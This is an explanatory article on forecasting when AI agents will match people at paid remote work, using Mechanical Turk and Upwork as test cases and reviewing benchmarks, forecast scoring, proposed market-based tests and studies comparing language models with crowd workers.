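# Forecasting when AI will match people at paid remote work, and online task markets as the test

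## Paid remote work, task markets and forecasts

Paid remote work is work that a person does on a computer, away from the client, and delivers over the internet. Most of it happens inside ordinary employment, where outsiders can rarely see the price of a single piece of work. They can see it on task markets, which are online platforms where clients post jobs and remote workers earn money by doing them. Each job has a description, a price and a client who accepts or refuses the result, so the market records what the work was and what somebody would pay for it.

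The usual examples of online task markets are Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Mechanical Turk, which Amazon ran from 2005 to 2026, offered microtasks such as labelling an image, which took seconds or minutes and usually paid a few cents. Upwork mainly offers freelance projects with a brief and an agreed price, which usually take hours or days. Together they cover an unusually wide range of work, from tagging photographs to drawing up building plans. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that could take jobs from strangers across that range, and deliver work they were willing to pay for, would be doing what a remote worker does. This raises the questions of when AI will match people across such work and how anyone would know.

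### How a microtask moved through Mechanical Turk

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk for its own use. The company had millions of small questions that software could not answer, such as whether a scanned page of Japanese ran vertically or horizontally, and wanted a way to pay people to answer them. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Two Amazon employees, Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, described how the service worked in 2006 in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, and the basic procedure stayed the same to the end.

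A client, or "requester", first wrote the task, which Amazon called a HIT (human intelligence task). A good HIT needed no context, such as "Is there a dog in this picture?" The requester set a price of at least one cent and could restrict the task to workers who had passed a test or had a high approval rate on earlier work. Requesters had to deposit the money in an Amazon account in advance, so that they could not take the answers without paying.

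Workers browsed a list that gave each task's title, reward and time limit. They could often preview a task before accepting it, and Amazon's documentation warned requesters that workers would skip tasks that paid too little for the effort. A worker who accepted a task either submitted an answer or "returned" the task unfinished, for no pay. The requester then approved the answer, which released the payment, or rejected it. If the requester did nothing, the answer was approved automatically, after 30 days under the standard policy in Amazon's *FAQs* (2026).

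Amazon charged a fee on top of the reward. By the time the service closed, its *Pricing* page listed the fee as 20% of the reward, with a minimum of one cent per answer and a further 20% on tasks that went to ten or more workers. Many requesters also paid several workers to do the same task. In the ACM Queue example, five workers look at one photograph and the requester accepts any answer that three of them agree on. At a reward of 2 cents, those five answers would have cost 15 cents under the later fees, because the one-cent minimum applied to each. To compete on price, an AI would have had to beat that total rather than the 2-cent reward.

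Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) provide the most detailed measurements of the work in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. They logged 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017, using a browser extension that workers chose to install, so the sample may lean towards people who took the work seriously. Median earnings were about $2 an hour. The median submitted task took 41 seconds, which would earn a little over 2 cents at that rate. Only 4% of workers averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

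Low rewards account for only part of this. Workers spent almost a third of the task time that Hara and colleagues recorded on tasks they then returned without pay, though they may have been away from their computers for some of that time. They weren't paid for searching for the next task either. Rejection was rare, at 0.6% of the submissions whose outcome the extension recorded, but workers had reason to fear it because a low approval rate shut them out of other jobs. Tasks usually paid a few cents, but Pew Research Center gives a range from nothing to $60.

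Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites an undated Amazon count of more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. It also reports that Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to help train AI models.

### How a freelance project moves through Upwork

Clients start a job on Upwork by writing a brief. Upwork advises them to state the goal, budget, deadline and deliverables, which are the files or other finished work they will receive. Freelancers respond with proposals, which they submit by spending tokens called "Connects". A basic account comes with ten Connects a month, and Upwork (2026) sells extra ones for $0.15 each. The client reviews profiles, work samples and feedback from earlier clients, perhaps interviews a few candidates by message or video, and makes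 an offer. Most clients hire within three days.

Upwork's *Decide between hourly and fixed-price contract* describes the two forms a contract can take. On an hourly contract, which pays at least $3 an hour, the freelancer logs time through a desktop program. Upwork bills the client every Monday, and the client has until Friday to dispute the hours. On a fixed-price contract, which pays at least $5, the two sides divide the job into one or more milestones. The client pays for a milestone in advance into escrow, an account from which neither side can withdraw money at will. Once the freelancer delivers, the client has 14 days to approve the work, which releases the money, or ask for changes.

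Upwork charges both clients and freelancers. Clients on the basic plan pay 3% or 5% on top of the price, and Upwork takes between 0% and 15% of the freelancer's earnings, at a rate fixed when the contract begins. With a 5% client fee and a 10% freelancer fee, a $200 project costs the client $210 and leaves the freelancer $180.

Afterwards, the client rates the freelancer from one to five stars. Under the rules in Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract*, neither side sees the other's review until both have written one or 14 days have passed. Public reviews stay on the freelancer's profile, where later clients can read them. A new freelancer, whether a person or an AI, starts with no reviews.

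*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 240 projects, mostly real freelance jobs. The median project took 11.5 hours, about a thousand times as long as the median Mechanical Turk task, and cost $200. A few very large jobs raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633. The freelancers supplied these figures, and the benchmark leaves out work that depends on a team or on talking to the client. However, its average project time matches that of 275 completed Upwork jobs that Mazeika and colleagues sampled separately.

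The market is large. Upwork (2026) reported 763,000 active clients in mid-2026 and $914 million of work passing through its platforms in the third quarter.

### AI agents and benchmarks

The AI models behind chatbots take in text or images and produce a reply. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps to complete a job. Given a freelance brief, it might open the client's files, write a program to process them, inspect the result and try again. An agent's scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, a memory and a procedure for working.

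Scaffolds can greatly affect how well a model performs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an agent working on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop does not run. The agent has to use a less capable program, while the professional whose work it must match may have had Photoshop. A poor result can therefore come from missing tools as well as a lack of ability.

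A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading. For paid work, the tasks may be old freelance projects, and experts may grade an AI agent's work by comparing it with what the original client bought. Models' scores are comparable because every model gets the same tasks. Comparing models is harder in a live market, where every job is different.

The benchmarks achieve that comparability by testing a narrower job than freelancers do. Brand and Burnham examined three such benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI and found that in all of them the agent receives a single written prompt, works alone and hands in a single set of outputs. A freelancer on Upwork has to win the job first, may need to find out what the client wants, and often has to redo the parts the client dislikes. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more and spend more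 of their time checking, but they do not think such scores would show that AI could take over whole professions.

### Four events that forecasts confuse

"AI will do the work of freelancers" can refer to at least four different events. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a short product video. The claim could mean that an AI can make the video, that it can make it for less than $200, that a client hires it to make the video, or that the freelancer loses the work.

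An AI can make a commissioned video if a reasonable client would accept the result. A claim of ability also needs a success rate. An agent that produces one acceptable video in ten attempts can do the task in some sense, but few clients would say it can. The claim must also specify a range of tasks, because an agent that is excellent at product videos may be useless at floor plans.

Whether the AI is cheaper depends on the price of running it, the time needed to check its work, and how often it succeeds. Suppose each attempt costs $5 in computing and $40 of the client's time to check, the client always spots a failure, and each new attempt has the same chance of success. If half of the attempts succeed, an acceptable video costs $90 on average ($45 divided by 0.5), well below the freelancer's $200. If one in five succeeds, it costs $225, more than the freelancer charges. Checking makes up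 most of the cost in both cases, so a more reliable model could save the client far more than one that is only cheaper to run. In their benchmark, Mazeika and colleagues use separate measures for the share of projects that an AI completes to a professional standard and for how far it lowers the cost of the whole set.

Who gets hired depends partly on the client's preferences. Some clients may stay with a person they trust, or want someone to hold responsible if the work goes wrong. Others may take the AI's video well before it equals the freelancer's, because it costs little and is good enough. Hiring records can also miss work done by AI, since a freelancer may win the contract, have an AI make the video and deliver it under their own name. Upwork already lets clients and freelancers direct AI agents to find talent, look for jobs and help manage work on its marketplace.

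Displacement is the hardest of these events to attribute to a cause. The freelancer might lose the $200 job but find others, or might use AI to make five videos a week instead of one. Lower prices might attract clients who had never commissioned videos before. Mazeika and colleagues note that electronic calculators took over the work of human calculators but could not do the new jobs those people moved into. They argue that AI may differ, because a system general enough to do all of today's remote work could probably learn the new jobs as well. People can also lose work for reasons that have little to do with AI. When Mechanical Turk closed, its workers lost their income from it regardless of what AI could do, and The Next Web noted that Amazon had given no reason beyond an unspecified "assessment".

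The four events can happen years apart and not necessarily in order. Two forecasters whose dates differ by ten years may agree about the technology but be predicting different events.

### How forecasters state a date

A forecast that anyone can check needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened. "AI matches freelancers" is too vague to check. "By 31 December 2030, an AI agent on public sale completes at least half of a named set of projects to the standard of the paid professional" is much more specific, although it doesn't specify who judges the work.

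Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over dates instead of a single year. One might give a 10% chance that AI will match people at paid remote work by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2031 and an 80% chance by the end of 2045, leaving 20% for later or never. The median forecast is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here the end of 2031. The forecaster may well think the event is unlikely to happen in 2031 itself, though readers often take the median as a prediction for that year.

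A group's median forecast is usually the middle answer when the members' answers are listed in order. A group of eleven can have a median of 2031 if nearly all its members expect 2031, or if five expect 2028, one expects 2031 and five expect 2060.

A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that something else happens. Someone might say 60% by 2030 if investment in AI keeps growing, and 20% if it collapses. If the same person puts the chance of a collapse at 25%, the overall forecast follows:

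0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50

Two people can agree on both conditional forecasts and still differ widely in their overall forecasts, because only one of them expects the collapse. Only the conditional forecast whose condition is met can be scored.

### How forecasts are scored

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, about eighty should occur. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't tell anyone which days are more likely to be wet.

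The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For each yes-or-no event, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the difference. The score is the average over all *N* events:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Take five events, of which the first four happened and the fifth did not:

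| Stated probabilities | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every event | (5 × 0.25) / 5 | 0.25 |
| 99% for every event | (4 × 0.0001 + 0.9801) / 5 | 0.196 |
| 80% for every event | (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 | 0.16 |
| 95% for the first four, 20% for the fifth | (4 × 0.0025 + 0.04) / 5 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who said 99% every time was on the right side as often as the one who said 80%, but did worse because a single confident miss raises the score so much. Exaggerating also makes the score worse on average. If someone believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

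Scorers can treat a distribution over dates as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each cut-off. If the event has not happened by the end of 2027, the 10% in the earlier example scores 0.01, while a forecast of 70% scores 0.49. Scorers can therefore check the early part of a long forecast years before its median date. But AI will match people across remote work for the first time only once, if ever, and nobody can build a calibration record from one event. Forecasters have to build their records on smaller questions that resolve sooner, and it is uncertain how far skill at those carries over to a date ten or twenty years away.

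## What a task market would test

In 1950 the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed what was for decades the best-known test of machine intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But simple tricks can fool the judge. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) recalls that programs in the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on Turing's idea, needed to imitate human typing errors to do well. Several researchers have proposed testing machines on paid work instead, though they disagree about which work to use and what counts as passing.

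### From conversation to employment

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005, which AI programs would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress towards that goal. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces Nilsson's sample of jobs, which includes dishwashers, roofer's helpers and marriage counsellors as well as programmers, paralegals and proofreaders. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and answered that human-level AI could hardly mean anything less, since people do all of them.

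Nilsson also made the test easier to apply. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he decided that a job would count if it could be automated, even if no one had automated it. Many jobs would vanish for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggested listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence.

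A professional exam can be much easier for a machine than the profession itself. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which passed the bar exam without the memory or reliable reasoning that practising law requires. The essay argues for milestones based on real tasks with economic consequences, because those are less likely to have an unexpectedly easy solution.

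Nilsson (2010) reports that Pat Hayes and Ken Ford objected to the goal itself, because the world has no shortage of people and so no need to automate everything they can do. Nilsson replied that employers would want AI systems that were cheaper than workers, however many workers there were. His reply makes cost part of the question, but the employment test measures only whether the work is acceptable.

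Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months (*My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, 2023). The AI would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could approve various steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Anthropic has tried something similar on a much smaller scale by having its model Claude run an office vending business. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Suleyman's test about an 18% chance of success before 2030 (*Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”*, 2024).

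Suleyman wanted to know what an AI could achieve in the world, not whether it was intelligent. This partly answers the complaint in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) that many capable people would fail at product development or refuse to try it, and that people in other professions could just as well propose running a lawsuit or a home renovation as the test. One reader replied that a system that could reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million would soon gather a lot of wealth and power, whatever else it could do. But the complaint still matters for forecasts about remote work, because success at starting a shop wouldn't show that an AI could edit a video or draw a floor plan.

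Ng's "Turing-AGI Test" comes closer to an ordinary remote job. A judge designs several days of work for either a computer or a skilled professional, and both can use the internet and programs such as a browser and Zoom. They might train as a call-centre operator, then take real calls and get regular feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng argues that developers end up tuning their models to any published test, at least indirectly, so the judge keeps the work secret in advance. A fixed test also samples only a narrow range of abilities. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports that a group of agent benchmarks together covered only 56.5% of work activities. Ng's judge can choose any activity, but Ng doesn't specify how many judges or jobs to use. If a single judge chose call-centre work, an AI that could do only that work might pass.

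None of these tests uses a task market. The closest early proposal involving Mechanical Turk seems to be *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020), named after the platform's workers. Efrat and Levy gave GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the kind of instructions that workers had received for writing language datasets. One task was to read a Wikipedia paragraph and write questions that it answered. Ten graduates judged the outputs leniently and found that between 0.2% and 4.2% followed the instructions, depending on the task. Efrat and Levy measured accuracy, not earnings. On Mechanical Turk, a worker with that record would have lost access to any task that required a high approval rate.

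Second Thoughts proposes measuring the percentage of freelance jobs on Upwork, Freelancer, Toptal and Fiverr that AI can do on its own. This keeps the breadth of Nilsson's test, at least for work done on a computer, and uses jobs that clients wanted done.

### What earning a living adds to doing the job

A freelancer's income depends only partly on skill at the work itself. The table lists what else freelancers need in an open market, and how a typical benchmark of pre-selected jobs removes those requirements.

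| Demand in an open market | What the benchmark's designers do instead |
|---|---|
| Choosing which jobs to attempt | Choose the jobs and give the agent all of them |
| Winning the client | Assign the work without any competition |
| Clarifying a vague brief | Supply a complete brief, and leave out jobs that need a conversation |
| Revising after feedback | Grade the first submission |
| Keeping a reputation | Grade each job separately, so one failure doesn't affect the next job |
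| Meeting identity rules | Run the agent themselves, without a worker's account |

Whether an agent makes money can depend on how often it wins clients. Suppose it can do a $50 job for $20, and each proposal costs it $2 in fees and computing. If one proposal in ten succeeds, the agent spends $20 on proposals for each job it wins and makes a $10 profit. If one in twenty succeeds, it spends $40 and loses $10 a job, though its work is just as good. A new agent with no reviews could easily start in that position. Microtasks don't require proposals, but workers still compete for them. The NZ Herald described Mechanical Turk workers racing to grab them.

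Mistakes can also do more harm in a market. An agent that fails one job in five scores 80% on a benchmark, and each failure lowers its score by the same amount. On Upwork, clients could leave bad public reviews after the first few failures, which would put off later clients, including those whose jobs the agent would have done well.

Some of these differences make a market easier for an agent than a benchmark. In a market, it can turn down jobs it can't do, ask the client what they meant, and fix a rejected draft. Suppose two agents can each do a fifth of the available projects, but only one can tell which fifth. A benchmark that makes them attempt every project would score both at 20%. In a market, the first might earn a good income, while the second would disappoint four clients out of five.

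### Ten jobs and three measures

People who agree on which jobs an AI can do may still disagree about how much of the market those jobs make up. Imagine ten jobs worth $2,400 in total, of which eight pay $50 each and two pay $1,000 each. An agent attempts all ten, at a cost of $20 per attempt, but completes only the $50 jobs.

The agent scores 80% by number of jobs but only 17% by value, because it completed $400 worth of work out of $2,400. It spent $200 on ten attempts, leaving a profit of $200. If it had recognised that it couldn't do the large jobs and skipped them, it would have saved $40 and made $240. An agent that could do only the two large jobs would score 20% by number and 83% by value, and would make $1,800 if it also attempted all ten.

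Suppose agents can first do the small jobs in 2027, one of the two large jobs in 2029, and the other in 2032. These dates are invented to show how the choice of measure affects a forecast.

| Year | Jobs completed | Share of jobs | Share of value | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 80% | 17% | $200 |
| 2029 | 9 | 90% | 58% | $1,200 |
| 2032 | 10 | 100% | 100% | $2,200 |

A forecaster asked when AI will do 80% of the work would answer 2027 if measuring by number of jobs and 2032 if measuring by value. If the threshold were half the work, the answer would still be 2027 by number of jobs but would move up to 2029 by value. A forecaster asked when an AI could first make a profit would also answer 2027.

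Real freelance markets are lopsided in much the same way, which is why the mean price in Mazeika and colleagues' sample was so far above the median. Nilsson's "fraction of jobs" has a similar ambiguity. A reader of Astral Codex Ten who was considering a bet about AI replacing knowledge workers asked whether to count individual positions or types of job. If AI replaced everyone in one very common occupation, the count of positions might change a lot and the count of job types hardly at all.

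### Objections to the market test

Profit can come from luck. Another reader of Language Log pointed out that a novelty gift or a fashion item can make a fortune after many similar products have failed, so one success is weak evidence of the seller's skill. Running many agents makes a lucky success likely. If each agent has a 1% chance of hitting the target by accident and a company runs 100 of them independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company could then report only the agent that succeeded.

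Starting capital causes a related problem, because it can buy stock and advertising. "Make $1 million" could also mean sales or profit, and a shop with $1 million in sales and $950,000 in costs has made only $50,000 in profit. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, the question *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* counts only net income and allows twelve months. A smaller version, *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, limits the starting money to $100 and excludes trading, gambling and anything else at which a crowd of agents could win by chance.

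Freelance work is less exposed to both problems. It needs little capital, and if an agent does a hundred jobs for different clients, one lucky success can't account for much of its record. If its true success rate is 50%, chance will usually move the measured rate by about five percentage points. This protection against luck depends on counting every job the agent attempted.

A harder objection is that task markets contain only work that someone can describe and send out. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an earlier essay by the same writer as the Second Thoughts piece, gives the example of deciding how to change a product plan after a competitor's announcement. An employee would draw on months of background that wouldn't fit in a short brief. For jobs full of dealings with colleagues or customers, the essay finds no self-contained project that would test the important skills. Before posting a job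 on Upwork, the client has often done what may be the difficult part, which is deciding what needs doing and separating it from the rest of the business.

A trial with Ng's training period and continuing feedback could test some of this missing work, but it would take much longer. Without them, forecasters should make a narrower claim. An AI that matched freelancers across Upwork would have matched people at a large and varied body of paid work, but forecasters shouldn't treat the date it did so as the date when AI matches salaried remote staff.

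The jobs posted on the market also change as AI improves. Suppose clients post 100 jobs a month and an AI agent can do 40 of them. Clients stop posting those 40 and run the agent themselves. A better agent can do those 40 and 15 of the remaining 60. It scores 25% on the current market, less than the first agent's original 40%, though it could do 55 of the original 100 jobs.

Second Thoughts recognised this problem in its own proposal and found no complete solution. One workaround is to count the jobs AI has completed, rather than the open jobs it could do. This count would show the combined effect of the AI tools in use, but only after a delay, and it couldn't be used to rate a new model. Freelancers who use AI without telling anyone would also distort it. Changes in the number, type and price of jobs offer further clues.

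Profit can mislead in the same way. Suppose competition among agents lowers the price of the eight small jobs in the earlier example from $50 to $25 each. The agent then earns $200, spends $200 and makes no profit, even though it does the same work as before.

Reusing an old set of jobs would keep the sample constant. However, solutions may leak into the training data of later models, and testers cannot keep the original clients available to answer questions and judge the results. It may work better to keep the same mix of jobs, by type and price, and commission new jobs to match it for each test. Some would be kinds of work that clients had stopped posting. Including them follows Nilsson's decision to test whether machines can do a job regardless of what has happened to it since.

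Finally, a platform could bar AI workers however good they are, for example by requiring each account to belong to an identified person. *Beyond the Turing Test* makes a similar point about employment in general, where licensing rules and cautious employers can keep people in jobs that a computer could do. A human account holder could get round an identity rule by submitting the AI's work, but if clients don't know this, the result won't show whether they would knowingly hire an AI. A test of ability can avoid the platform's rules by recruiting clients directly. Someone forecasting earnings has to predict the rules as well.

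### Writing criteria that can settle the question

Vague criteria can undo this care. Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* requires that AI has fully automated the jobs, that the systems are on sale and used at scale, and that no part of the jobs needs human workers. A user pointed out that these are different conditions and asked which of them counted. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* can be settled by a direct demonstration, a vote by a small committee or a "confident credible statement" from the system's developers, who have an interest in making one.

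A published score is easier to check. Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* relies on a leaderboard that shows how often AI work is good enough for a "reasonable client". But the question leaves out the same parts of freelancing as the benchmark.

Someone also has to rule on unclear cases. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the prediction market Kalshi leaves this to a member of staff, while Polymarket relies on votes by holders of a cryptocurrency, who lose money if they vote with the minority. This gives them a reason to guess what others will choose as well as what is true.

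The following criteria would settle a forecast of whether, by 31 December 2030, an AI agent on public sale will match the ability of paid freelancers across a representative set of projects.

1. An organiser with no ties to an AI developer records the mix of projects that clients completed on Upwork and one other large task market in 2026, by type and price. The organiser then recruits clients to commission 200 new projects in the same proportions. If either market later closes, as Mechanical Turk did, the 2026 mix still stands.
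2. The agent and a professional freelancer each do every project. Both can put written questions to the client and revise their work twice. The client judges the results without knowing who did which. At the mean price in Mazeika and colleagues' sample, the freelancers would cost about $127,000.
3. The developer names one version of the agent, with its scaffold, before seeing any project. The agent gets one attempt at each, and all 200 results count.
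4. People may help the agent only with acts that the law reserves for a person. The agent may buy software but may not pay people to do the work. Otherwise it could win a $1,000 project, pass it to a freelancer for $800 and appear to have done it.
5. The agent passes if clients accept at least 95% as much of its work as of the freelancers' work, both by number of projects and by total price. If clients accept 180 of the freelancers' projects, worth $110,000, the agent needs 171 worth $104,500.
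6. The agent must also cost less in total than the freelancers, including failed attempts and the time clients spend answering questions and checking work.
7. Three judges, named in advance, settle disputes by majority vote. The event happens on the day the agent completes the last project of a test it passes. If nobody runs the test by the deadline, the question is void.

These rules leave out finding clients, building a reputation and getting permission to work, so earnings need a separate question. By the same date, will an AI agent that starts with no more than $100 make $10,000 after costs within twelve months on a public task market? The account must identify the worker as an AI, and the ban on paying people to do the work still applies. The money must come from at least 100 clients, with no more than 5% from any one of them. Each developer may enter only one agent account and must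 register it in advance. If every large platform bars AI workers, the answer is no, even if an agent has already passed the test of ability.

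## Experiments with Mechanical Turk tasks

Microtasks are much easier to turn into a test than freelance projects, because most take a person under a minute and many have a right answer. Researchers have tested the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT on microtasks in two ways. Some gave the model the web page a worker would see and had it fill in the form. Others gave it only the question, usually a piece of text to label, and compared its answers with workers' answers.

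### Filling in the worker's form

Xu, Kordi and colleagues (2024) built *Tur[k]ingBench*, a benchmark of 158 real Mechanical Turk tasks. Most came from jobs that they and their collaborators had posted over the years, so the collection leans towards language-research tasks, such as paraphrasing sentences, checking facts and rating dialogue, with some work on images and video. They dropped tasks that had unclear instructions or lacked essential files. The average page had 15.6 fields to fill in. The AI agent worked on a copy of the site, where it could type, click, tick boxes and scroll.

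The workers' original answers served as the answer key. A multiple-choice answer had to match the workers' majority answer. For tick-boxes, the score was the number of boxes that both the agent and the workers ticked, divided by the number that either ticked. An agent that ticked A and B where the workers had ticked B and C would score one third. For written answers, the program measured the overlap in wording with each worker's answer and took the best match. The overall score was the average of these scores, so it gives partial credit and doesn't show how many tasks the agent completed.

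The best model, a version of GPT-4 that received both an image of the page and its code, scored 41.7% in early 2024 with seven worked examples. Leaving every field alone scored 7.8%, because some fields needed no change. The newer GPT-4o scored 32.4% in August 2024, though it received only the code around each field. One of the researchers checked 134 of GPT-4o's answers by hand and agreed with 60% of them.

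A script that copied the workers' answers back into the forms scored 100%, which confirmed that the forms and the scoring worked. A new worker would have scored lower, since people phrase answers differently and disagree about labels. The gap between GPT-4's 41.7% and a new worker's score was therefore smaller than the gap to 100%, but the comparison didn't include new workers, so it is unclear how much smaller.

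The test was easier than the job in some ways. The agent received the names of the fields that counted and never had to move between pages, and Xu and colleagues left 17 harder tasks out of the comparison. They concluded that models were still far from automating crowd work. Models had improved since 2020, when most of GPT-2's output in Efrat and Levy's test wasn't in the right format. But every model in the TurkingBench comparison is now more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do in 2026.

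### Labelling text

Models did much better when they didn't have to operate a web page. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate posts. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, which of six topics it covered, and whether its writer wanted to keep or repeal a US law. Trained political science students, Mechanical Turk workers and ChatGPT all received the same instructions. Gilardi and colleagues tried to hire good Mechanical Turk workers by requiring Amazon's "Master" status and an approval rate above 90%.

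On average, ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the workers did. The comparison includes only texts on which two students had agreed, which removes many of the ambiguous ones. ChatGPT still made plenty of mistakes, scoring between 59% and 83% on the simple question of relevance, depending on the set of texts.

Gilardi and colleagues also measured how often two annotators gave a text the same label. Two workers agreed 56% of the time and two students 79%. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% of the time, or 97% at a setting that made its output less random. This consistency is useful, but two runs of one model aren't independent opinions. Their agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a program that labelled every tweet "relevant" would always agree with itself.

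Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

Other early studies mostly found the same pattern. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one task and equalled them on two others. But *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) cites researchers who found ChatGPT's labels inconsistent, and others who advised users to validate the model each time because results depended so much on the data and the task.

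Models have kept their advantage over crowd workers in newer work. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, while 165 US crowd workers agreed with the coders less. The workers disagreed more on texts that had also divided the coders, so they weren't simply clicking at random.

Trained people still have an edge on some harder labelling. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), models scored the structure of spoken stories. The best model's agreement with human coders was 0.794, compared with 0.872 between the coders. Having a person check the model's first pass cut the time by about 65%. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models miss the deeper context in hate speech and sarcasm, and that small changes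 to the instructions can change their labels.

The thirtyfold price advantage now depends on the model. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), paying three crowd workers to label one example cost £0.41, including platform fees. Labeling the same example would cost at most $0.0025 with a model the researchers ran themselves, but about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. The cheapest model won't always be good enough, since smaller models did poorly on the Mandarin stories.

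Crowd work can also cost more than its listed price. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. The researchers had to throw out the answers of 23 of the 41 workers but still pay those workers. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students.

### When the workers use AI too

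All these comparisons assume that the workers did the work themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tested that assumption in June 2023 in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, which is slow work for a person and easy for ChatGPT. To detect ChatGPT's writing, they trained a classifier on summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed, and on summaries that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on examples it hadn't seen. The researchers also logged keystrokes. Five workers' summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human.

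The classifier attributed 21 of the 46 new summaries to ChatGPT at a probability threshold of 50% and 15 at a threshold of 98%, which gives the widely quoted range of 33% to 46%. These figures come from 44 workers doing one task that suited ChatGPT unusually well, though The Next Web reported that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to complete their tasks. Given sampling error alone, the true share for that task could be from about 20% to 61%.

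Workers' hidden use of AI can distort a comparison with a model in either direction. Suppose a model labels 85% of texts correctly and unaided workers label 70% correctly. If 40% of the workers copy the model's answers, the group scores 76% (0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 70), and the model's lead shrinks from 15 points to 9. But if researchers use the workers' answers as the answer key, some of the model's mistakes are marked correct, which overstates its accuracy.

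Gilardi and colleagues probably avoided most of this. Trained students wrote the answer key, and two workers agreed only 56% of the time, a rate that would probably have been higher if many of them had been copying ChatGPT.

Later studies measured AI use in several ways. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the summary task on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy on both platforms. They flagged people who copied questions out and pasted longer text in, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that compared several platforms, looking for surveys completed by chatbots.

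Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had the most direct evidence, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, against 712,930 of the workers' submissions.

| Study | Platform and date of data | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries classified as AI-written | 33–46% |
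| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries classified as AI-written | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | People flagged for AI use | 84% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | People flagged for AI use | 8% |
| Retraction Watch | Mechanical Turk, reported in 2026 | Surveys apparently completed by chatbots | 16% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022–February 2026 | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% |

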